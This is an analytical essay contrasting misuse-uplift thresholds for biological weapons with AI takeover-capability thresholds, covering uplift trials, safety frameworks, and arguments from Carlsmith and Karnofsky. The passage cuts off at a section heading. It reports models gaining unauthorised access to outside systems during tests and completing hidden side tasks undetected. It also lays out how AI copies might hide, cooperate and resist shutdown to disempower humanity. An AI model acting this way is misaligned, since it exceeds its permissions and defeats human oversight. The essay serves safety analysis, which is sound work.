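# Misuse-Uplift Thresholds and Takeover-Capability Thresholds: Two Limits on Safe AI Capability

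## Two meanings of "too capable to be safe"

People call an AI system too capable to be safe for two different reasons, and each implies a limit on capability. The first is that it may help human attackers cause mass harm. The misuse-uplift threshold is the capability level at which an AI system meaningfully raises attackers' ability to cause severe harm. Uplift is the gain over the tools they would otherwise have, as when an AI system helps someone with a science degree do what they couldn't have done with textbooks and a search engine. The second reason is that AI systems might themselves take power from humanity and keep it. The takeover-capability threshold is the level at which AI systems, if they tried, would have a non-trivial chance of permanently disempowering humanity despite existing countermeasures, meaning everything humans do that limits what a hostile AI system could achieve.

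A model can be past the misuse limit and well short of the takeover limit. Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, is probably such a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, treats it as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure the model has this ability, and assumes it does out of caution. The company judged that the model falls short of a higher threshold, at which it could replace the handful of world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

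The card contains no comparable finding about takeover. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from the model acting against its developers' intentions as "low rather than very low", but that rating doesn't measure what the model could do if it tried. Still, the model's known weaknesses make it hard to believe that Mythos 5.1 could overpower one government, let alone all of them. In biology, Anthropic found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. In AI research, it places the model well below its own staff.

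Someone worried about novices with pathogens would say the model is safe only behind strong safeguards, while someone worried about takeover would say it is safe for now. Anthropic's practice follows from the worry about novices. It offers one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as two products. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newer model still falls short of the higher biology threshold, and agreed more tentatively that the risk from misalignment remains low.

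### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Anthropic can make two products from one model because what a model can do differs from what it will do for a given user. Capability is what a system can achieve when it tries. Propensity is how likely the system is to use a capability harmfully. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as refusals, monitoring, limits on access, or training that shapes the model's aims. Confusing these leads to bad measurements. For example, a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score poorly on a test of what it knows about them, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse.

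Risk can also change while capability stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems while taking security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had put them online. Although no model had become more capable, learning of such incidents made Anthropic less certain how its models behave, and the company cited incident disclosures of this kind when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low".

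*Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, distinguishes misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI is. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The summary also lists two sources of harm that involve no adversary, honest mistakes by an AI system and damage from interactions among many agents, and neither threshold is designed to catch these.

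Loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase for the extreme case in a 2025 essay series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers that hold it. In a loss-of-control scenario, this happens on such a scale, and goes uncorrected to such a degree, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Carlsmith is wary of the word "takeover" because it suggests a single coordinated plot. Many systems with different aims could go rogue separately, fight and trade among themselves, and still finish with all the power. The term "takeover-capability threshold" covers that outcome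 too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines these concepts in an argument for safety. The company makes a claim about capability, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a claim about propensity, that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other forms of misalignment. A takeover-capability threshold bears only on the claim about capability. While that claim holds, a mistake about the model's aims is survivable, but once it fails, the argument depends entirely on the claims about propensity and safeguards.

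### What a capability threshold does

Developers publish safety frameworks that state which model capabilities would worry them and what they would do about each. The frameworks set capability thresholds, so that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, used the term "tripwire" for a capability that could pose catastrophic risk and therefore triggers strong and possibly expensive protection. At the end of 2024, three leading developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to produce something similar.

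Mythos 5.1 is an example of this conditional. Because Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic training work towards known weapons, it screens conversations with classifiers in real time, controls who may get an exemption, rewards people who report ways round the safeguards, and secures the weights against theft. With these protections in place, the company judges the remaining risk of catastrophe from such weapons to be low, though "still not negligible".

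A model that crosses a threshold can still be safe to use or release, but its developer has to do more first. "Too capable to be safe" is shorthand for "too capable to be safe without Y", where Y depends on the danger. Screening the public's questions about pathogens does little against a model that is working against its developer and already has access to the developer's computers, and security that confines such a model does little to stop an obedient one from helping a stranger cause harm.

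### Carlsmith's useful-but-safe range

Much of the interest in the takeover limit comes from the hope that AI can help make AI safe. In a later essay of the same series, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" of capability (more plainly, a useful-but-safe range). AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of advanced AI, if people can get them to do the work. Given the countermeasures, they also have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability.

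Carlsmith's upper limit concerns only takeover, not misuse. A model that could coach a novice through making a weapon, but has no route to power over humanity, is still below it. Mythos 5.1 without its biology safeguards would therefore very likely count as safe in Carlsmith's narrow sense, though Anthropic plainly does not regard that version as fit for general release.

The phrase "given the countermeasures" also means that the limit rises as defences improve, since a model that could copy itself out of a badly defended data centre may be unable to escape a well defended one. Carlsmith notes that AI labour can help to improve these defences, and the essay describes other protective work too. AI systems could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They could find and fix weaknesses in the world's software, watch for rogue AI activity, and speed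 up the development of diagnostics and vaccines. They could also forecast risks, and help rival developers or states verify that each is keeping an agreement to slow down.

The upper limit determines which systems people may use for all of this. Carlsmith thinks this matters because of two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely speed up the work that makes the next ones safe. If developers use huge amounts of AI labour to advance capabilities while safety research still depends on human labour, Carlsmith expects capabilities to quickly outpace control unless there is a great deal of deliberate restraint. Setting the limit too low therefore takes the best available labour away from protective work, while setting it too high means that researchers work with systems that could disempower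 everyone.

The limit also matters for deciding when to slow down. If the world can manage only so much restraint, Carlsmith suggests that using it inside the range helps most, because AI systems can then fill the extra time with protective work. A pause before the range mostly adds time for human research, and a pause above it happens when systems that could take over already exist. Carlsmith rightly does not treat this argument as decisive. Early restraint may make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have had practice at it, and a plan to race to the limit and then slow down invites doubt about whether anyone will slow down.

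AI systems above the range can still do protective work, but they also have the option of disempowering humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to take it. A system below the limit lacks the means to do this even if its aims are bad. Above the limit, safety depends in large part on the systems having good aims, and increasingly so as the routes to takeover become easier and more numerous. Carlsmith leaves open whether there is any useful range below the limit, since AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can help much.

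### One scale for many abilities

This picture puts "capability" on a single line, with the frontier of AI development moving along it past fixed marks. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called the single line an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one for a toy model as long as readers remember that it is a toy. Wentworth objected more strongly to the idea that each developer has some highest level of capability that it can deploy safely, because safety depends on much besides capability. The most capable system that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far beyond what it can deploy safely with the coordination its staff actually achieve. Developers also differ from one another, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Wentworth also complained that the essay reflects the worries people voice in debate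 more accurately than the ways in which future systems will fail.

Carlsmith replied that several of these complications had already appeared in an earlier essay, including that capability has many dimensions and that there are many developers. Carlsmith had tried more elaborate versions but settled on the simple one, and still found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep pace.

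That is a fair defence of using the line to think about strategy, but a weaker defence of using it to judge a particular model, because real models have uneven abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 from an exercise in which teams used the model on hard scientific problems. Of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Yet no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was excellent at literature review and computation but poor at judging what was new or important. Its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, had weak original ideas in biology but gave some of the strongest performances Anthropic had measured at completing hidden side tasks without detection. A single score would combine abilities that matter for different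 dangers.

Carlsmith allows that each kind of protective work may also have its own capability range, since helping rivals coordinate might take less capability than alignment research. The takeover limit depends on how much power people voluntarily give AI systems. Carlsmith points out that AI systems can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if they already do most of its security work. Two identical models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit if one were confined to a test environment and the other ran a country's armed forces.

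The single line is most misleading when someone marks both thresholds on it and measures the distance between them. The misuse-uplift threshold depends on who the attackers are and what other resources they have, while the takeover-capability threshold depends on what AI systems can do on their own behalf and what stands in their way. For general-purpose models that improve at most things from one generation to the next, one line is an acceptable approximation of the order of events, but it doesn't work for specialised systems. A model that only designs proteins might give a skilled attacker a great deal of help, but no improvement in its protein designs would ever make it capable of seeking power.

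## How a misuse-uplift threshold is defined and measured

To apply a misuse-uplift threshold, a developer has to decide who the attackers are, which harm they are attempting, what they could do without the system, and how large a gain is meaningful. Developers have worked this out most fully for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of the leading AI companies that belong to the forum. The frameworks use slight variations on one test, which is whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

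### Attacker, harm, baseline and size

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money, equipment and materials to the rungs of a ladder. The attacker already has some rungs, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A model that explains basic laboratory technique adds several rungs for a novice but none for a virologist. A model that helps design something new may add the one rung a state laboratory lacks, but it barely helps a novice who has no laboratory. The same model can therefore cross the threshold for one attacker but not for another.

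The description also includes how much time and money the attackers have. Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed attackers with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to work. The same novices with only a weekend and no budget would need a far more capable model to make progress.

The choice of harm also affects how high the threshold is. Helping someone copy a known weapon takes less capability than helping them invent one, so many frameworks have separate thresholds for the two. Anthropic calls the lower one CB-1 and the higher one CB-2, and placed Mythos 5.1 between them. A threshold that counted attacks with a handful of victims would be lower than either.

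Companies disagree most clearly about the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. Suppose novices complete a dangerous step 3% of the time with 2023 tools, and each new generation of public models raises that rate by a third. After five generations, the rate is 12.6%, so the fifth model gives an uplift of 4.2× over the 2023 baseline. But each model gives only 1.3× over its predecessor, so a developer that always compares with the latest public models could pass all five as harmless.

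The fixed-year baseline avoids this, and it is suited to measuring how much danger AI has added altogether. It is less useful for judging what a company achieves by restricting one particular model, because safeguards on a new model prevent little if attackers can download an equally capable one for free. The forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question, and a developer could reasonably report uplift against both baselines.

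The companies also haven't agreed on how large an uplift must be to cross the threshold. Their frameworks use the words "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves the decision to the developer's judgement. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with AI. If people without AI never succeed, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that requires the highest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is useful as a warning but is a poor measure of uplift. On a hard task with few participants, the group without AI may score zero by bad luck, and a single success in the other group then makes the ratio infinite.

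### From uplift to expected harm

A ratio also leaves out most of what determines the danger. A simple formula puts it back:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose people make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.2 expected successes a year, or one every five years. If an AI system raises the chance to 0.3%, the result is 0.6 a year, or one every twenty months. The probability of at least one success in a given year rises from about 18% to about 45%. (These numbers are invented for illustration, and 200 serious attempts a year would be a great many for biological weapons.)

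Whether this threefold uplift matters depends on the harm each success does:

| Deaths per successful attack | Expected deaths a year at 0.1% | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |

Few people would restrict a widely useful technology to avoid two expected deaths a year, when ordinary policing might prevent as many. But people would accept almost any safeguard to avoid the expected deaths in the last row. The number of attempts matters as much as the harm. With 2 attempts a year instead of 200, every figure for expected deaths would be a hundred times smaller. A rise in probability from one in a billion to three in a billion is also a threefold uplift, but it is too small to worry about.

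Uplift trials estimate only how AI changes the chance of success, usually for just part of the work. AI may also lead more people to try, by making the project look feasible. If attempts rose by half in the example while the chance of success tripled, expected successes would reach 0.9 a year. A more skilful attack may also kill more people.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected real-world risk to increase by less than the uplift measured in a laboratory trial. They judged that a future trial showing a 5× uplift would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This discount seems sensible, since outbreaks have other human causes and a trial provides novices with a laboratory.

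This calculation does not depend on the AI system's own goals. The number of attempts accounts for human malice, which developers take as given because some people already intend harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that terrorist groups were quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, and argues that people should expect the same with AI. Because malice is already accounted for, researchers can run trials with well-meaning volunteers and need to measure only how much the AI helps them.

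### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

Written tests that a computer can mark are the easiest evidence to collect. One of the hardest, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix problems with laboratory work on viruses. Experts with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialties. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

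Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk and found that models had scored nearly perfectly on most public tests. They argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is hard to interpret because an attacker must also think of the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work.

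Anthropic's testing reflects the same asymmetry. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which aim to show that it is above. Most of its tests were rule-out tests. Some could serve as either, such as two long automated tasks on planning work with viruses, where a score under 50% counted as ruling the capability out and a score over 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.

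In red-teaming, experts question a model to see how much dangerous help they can get from it. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming Opus 4. They reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but also critical errors by the model that would have stopped many real attackers. Such exercises are good at identifying the steps where a model helps. They are much worse at measuring how much it adds because, as Vaccaro and colleagues object, red-teamers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine and tend to stop once the model produces harmful text.

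Randomised trials make that comparison directly by giving one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI system alone, to see whether the people contribute anything. Such trials take months and cannot use the real task, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical. They were rare when Opus 4 came out. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other companies, although Meta had run one for its earlier model Llama 3.

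### The planning trial behind Anthropic's 2025 decision

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections than any of its earlier models had needed. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

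The internet group scored 25% ± 13 points on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13 points, an uplift of 2.53×. The uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70×. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

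That was the right reading for groups this small. With both scores at the ends of their margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×, a range that includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs. Ho and Berg point out that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5× unless the marking scheme allowed scores above 100%.

The trial's scores measure how good a plan was, but the formula for expected attacks requires the chance that an attack succeeds. Every participant had at least one critical failure, with or without Claude. A plan whose score rises from 25% to 63% but still contains a fatal mistake may be no more useful in practice, or it may be one correction away from working. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

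### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest test of novices doing laboratory work. Earlier laboratory trials had been tiny. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, though both groups did surprisingly well on the basic tasks.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure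 in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the completion rate or more than doubling it.

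The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4× uplift on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

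The trial was much less informative than its size suggests. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for people like the participants, but a moderate one remains possible.

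### Why better plans did not become laboratory success

Evidence of uplift on tasks done outside the lab kept getting stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an uplift of roughly 3.4× by Vaccaro and colleagues' method. Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. CSIS cites another study, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

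These results differ from the laboratory results partly because the researchers counted different things. Someone can get credit for a partly correct plan or a single right answer, whereas the main laboratory measure was completion of a whole sequence. A real improvement at one stage may not show up in the final count if most people get stuck at another. This problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because the whole operation takes place on computers and testers can run it from beginning to end in a closed environment.

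The usual explanation for the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The trial provides some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching a technique teaches things that a description can't. Hong and colleagues also suspect that novices could not make full use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

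*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes one of the core tasks using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It suggests that many participants failed because they used the wrong materials or method, rather than because they lacked hands-on skill. Participants had to choose the right starting materials before any bench work, and could do so entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right ones, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so as many as 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

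Much of the trouble was bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of mid-2025 made consequential mistakes that the models of 2026 no longer make. Uplift should rise as answers improve if wrong answers were the obstacle, whereas a better chatbot would not help much with poor manual skill. The 41% is probably too high, since people who picked the right materials may also have been better at everything else. The reanalysis also covers only the people with AI, so it shows where they failed but not how far they would have outpaced the internet group. It is still a good reason not to apply the trial's null result to current models.

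Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded in growing cells, a technique the trial's designers had expected to be difficult, which supports part of this argument. But very few novices completed the core tasks, which is evidence against it. Neither trial measures how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the laboratory skills and can spot a wrong answer.

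### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place for Opus 4, it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stricter standard for any model that had reached the threshold or that, like Opus 4, the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

One reason for such a rule is that the two possible mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model triples attackers' success, from 0.2 to 0.6 a year. The expected increase is then 0.04 successes a year. If each success kills a million people, that is 40,000 expected deaths a year from a model that is probably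 harmless. If each kills five, it is one expected death every five years, and the same rule looks far too cautious.

Another reason is that trials take time. The 153-person trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. A company that waited for proof of uplift would meanwhile be offering the model to everyone. Anthropic also wanted to develop and test its protections before it needed them, and it kept the option of removing them if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

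One objection is that this puts the threshold too low. Nobody can prove that a capable general-purpose model gives no dangerous help, and the tests are so imprecise that almost every strong model will fall into the uncertain range. Companies would then burden legitimate biologists with refusals and false alarms over models that don't help attackers. The laboratory trial partly supports this objection, because the AI group had access to models including Opus 4 and completed the core tasks no more often than the other group.

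I don't think the evidence supports the strongest version of this complaint. The trial gave people eight weeks, while the attacker in Anthropic's threshold had up to a year, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Ho and Berg, who are otherwise critical of companies' biological testing, found no strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified. The protections also imposed a fairly small burden, since they targeted extended help with weapons work, left most of biology alone, and required a moderate amount of extra computing. "Cannot rule out" would have been much harder to defend if the only available safeguard had been to withhold the model altogether.

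Under such a rule, a company acts at a capability level below its written threshold. The gap depends on how good its tests are, so a better test could raise the level at which it acts without any change in the model. When a developer switches on its strictest biological safeguards, outsiders can therefore infer that the developer is uncertain, but not that the model gives attackers significant help.

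### Warning levels between the thresholds

At a higher threshold, the burden of proof can be reversed. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Even so, it added protections, and it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

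A 2026 proposal for intermediate warning levels starts from this case. A company can conclude that a model has crossed a limit such as CB-2 only with evidence close to the complete development of a weapon, which it cannot ethically gather. It can conclude that the model has not crossed the limit by naming just one part of the process that is missing or uncertain. This biases judgments towards "not crossed", even among people acting in good faith, and leaves any extra protection to the company's discretion.

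The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would be tied to a bottleneck and to something a company can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish or how much human correction the model's work needs. Developers would commit to the levels and the response to each before seeing the results. Partial evidence would count in favour of more protection, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

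This approach does not say where the levels should be, and setting them involves the same uncertainty about how a test score relates to an attack. The laboratory trial shows this difficulty for novices. People with AI got further at nearly every step and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. Their results might well have crossed a warning level based on speed or partial progress, but would not have crossed one based on completed tasks.

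## How a takeover-capability threshold is defined and assessed

An uplift trial, however imprecise, measures something close to what developers worry about. Nobody can run a comparable trial of takeover, because a successful attempt would be the disaster developers are trying to prevent. Assessors therefore have to start from a definition and use indirect evidence to judge whether particular models meet it.

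AI systems are past the takeover-capability threshold if they would have a non-trivial chance of taking over if they tried. This wording follows Carlsmith, who puts no number on "non-trivial". The size of the loss suggests that the number should be low. If takeover killed everyone, a 0.1% chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths. Even if takeover left people alive but powerless, few people would knowingly accept the risks that a cut-off of 50%, or even 5%, would permit.

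The words "if they tried" mean that the threshold doesn't depend on the system's aims. An AI system with excellent aims can be past the threshold, just as a loyal army is capable of a coup, and a hostile chatbot that can't finish a day's work unaided is below it. The words also mean that the attempt must be real, since a model that fails a sabotage exercise because it is holding back has shown less than its full ability.

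### What has to be settled first

Assessors can place a model above or below this threshold only after specifying how many copies are running, what the copies can access, whether they cooperate, and how ready people are to respond.

Whether an AI system crosses a takeover-capability threshold can depend on how many copies are running and what they have access to, as well as on how skilled the system is. For example, one copy of a system with the skills of a competent software engineer has no route to power in a sealed test environment. Ten thousand copies that maintain their developer's computers might be able to seize those computers, but that would still fall far short of taking over the world. A hundred million copies with the same skills might be past the threshold if they run banks, power grids and military equipment.

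Cooperation is the hardest of these to settle. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they may well have similar aims, but each copy sees only its own work and needs a channel to reach the others, and people can monitor that channel. Models from rival developers have less in common. Preparedness matters because a group of rogue agents that could run unnoticed for months might last only a day once a company started looking for it. The most useful assessments of 2026 specify these conditions, and their conclusions hold only when the conditions are met.

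### The chance of trying and the chance of succeeding

The overall risk is a product:

risk = chance that the systems try × chance that they succeed if they try

The threshold concerns only the second factor. Suppose a family of models has a 5% chance of ever trying, and a 0.1% chance of success if it does. The risk is 1 in 20,000. If later versions have the same aims but a 20% chance of success, the risk is 1 in 100, two hundred times higher. (These numbers are invented.)

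The formula always holds, but its two factors are not independent. A system that weighs its chances will hold back while an attempt would fail, and may act once an attempt would work. Good behaviour by models that could not have succeeded is therefore weak evidence of how models that could succeed will behave, and a developer can't assume the 5% will stay the same from one generation to the next.

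METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* similarly divides the work into separate assessments of alignment, control (whether a developer's own agents could get away with serious harm), and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two mainly address whether AI systems would try to cause such harm and whether they would succeed. The faster research moves, the sooner both of those assessments go out of date.

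Past the threshold, safety depends on AI systems choosing not to take power, a situation Carlsmith calls "vulnerability to motivations". This vulnerability is greater when an AI system has many routes to power, because its scruples have to rule out every one of them, and when success is likely, because even a mild desire for power may then make an attempt worthwhile.

The number of systems that would have to take part also matters. Suppose each of 20 separately trained systems has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 18%, and one would be enough if any system could take over alone. If all 20 had to join in, the chance would be negligible, unless similar training had given them similar aims. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk focus too often on the extreme case, in which AI systems could take over very easily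 and in many ways. The first systems past the threshold might have one difficult route that requires thousands of copies to cooperate, and people would have a much better chance of blocking it.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering humans and gaining more resources, even if each system could do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Much writing about takeover instead assumes a system far more intelligent than any human, which could out-plan its opponents and invent weapons they can't match.

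The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, and once it ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run copies. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

copy-years = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × 3.15 × 10^7)

Karnofsky takes both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated computing needs by comparison with biology. The inputs are 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for each copy. The result is about 300 million copies working for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

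The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training occupied the hardware for six months, the same hardware could run about 630 million copies. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Ten times as much computation per copy would leave 30 million copy-years, and a system that needed only 10^27 operations to train would yield about 300,000 copy-years if each copy used the original amount of computation. That would still be a formidable workforce, larger than Google's when Karnofsky wrote, but no longer comparable to the population of a large country.

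Karnofsky treats the first 300 million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the copies too.

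Limiting the number of copies of an AI system helps if security is good. Karnofsky objects that in a world with few AI systems and plenty of ordinary computers, a single escaped system would find a great deal of unused hardware and little competition for it. This argument assumes that the system escapes and then acquires the hardware without anyone stopping it.

### Objections to the argument from numbers

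Karnofsky argues that the copies could take over even though they would be software in buildings that humans power, cool and repair. He says AI systems could pay, persuade or threaten people into acting for them, and that companies and armies will probably have connected AI to robots and weapons anyway, because it is useful. This is a good answer to the claim that software can't affect the physical world, but it is less convincing about whether AI systems could stay in power. To do that without human cooperation, they would need to keep mines, power stations and chip factories running. They could do so with enough capable robots or enough coerced people, so takeover capability depends partly on robotics and on how much of the economy people have already handed over.

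A second criticism is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems might hold one another in check. Karnofsky grants that this works against many other stories about dangerous technology but says it fails if the AI systems are willing to cooperate with each other against humans, because what matters then is the total on each side. That is true, but critics mainly dispute that the systems would be willing to cooperate. Systems with different aims would each have to trust the others to share power afterwards, and any of them might do better by reporting the plot. Carlsmith similarly argues that law-abiding AI systems competing in the economy would make it harder for rogue ones to gain outsized wealth, but doubts that this is the best focus for safety work. The objection has little force if the systems are copies of a single model, because they may have no differences to settle.

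People might also notice what was happening and switch the systems off. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares takeover to a revolution, in which people who have avoided doomed uprisings quickly join the fight once they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, the systems mostly behave well until they have computers that humans can't easily shut down. This is plausible if the systems are patient and good at hiding, but assessors have to show those abilities separately because the number of copies doesn't provide them.

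More copies also won't necessarily make up for poor judgement. If a model is bad at anticipating what an opponent will do, all its copies may make the same mistake, whereas a hundred million people would have different blind spots. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming human-level ability at everything a remote worker does, but the models of 2026 are well above that level at some tasks and below it at others. His argument shows that superhuman intelligence isn't necessary for a takeover, but it doesn't show that enough copies of any existing model could carry one out.

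### What assessors test instead

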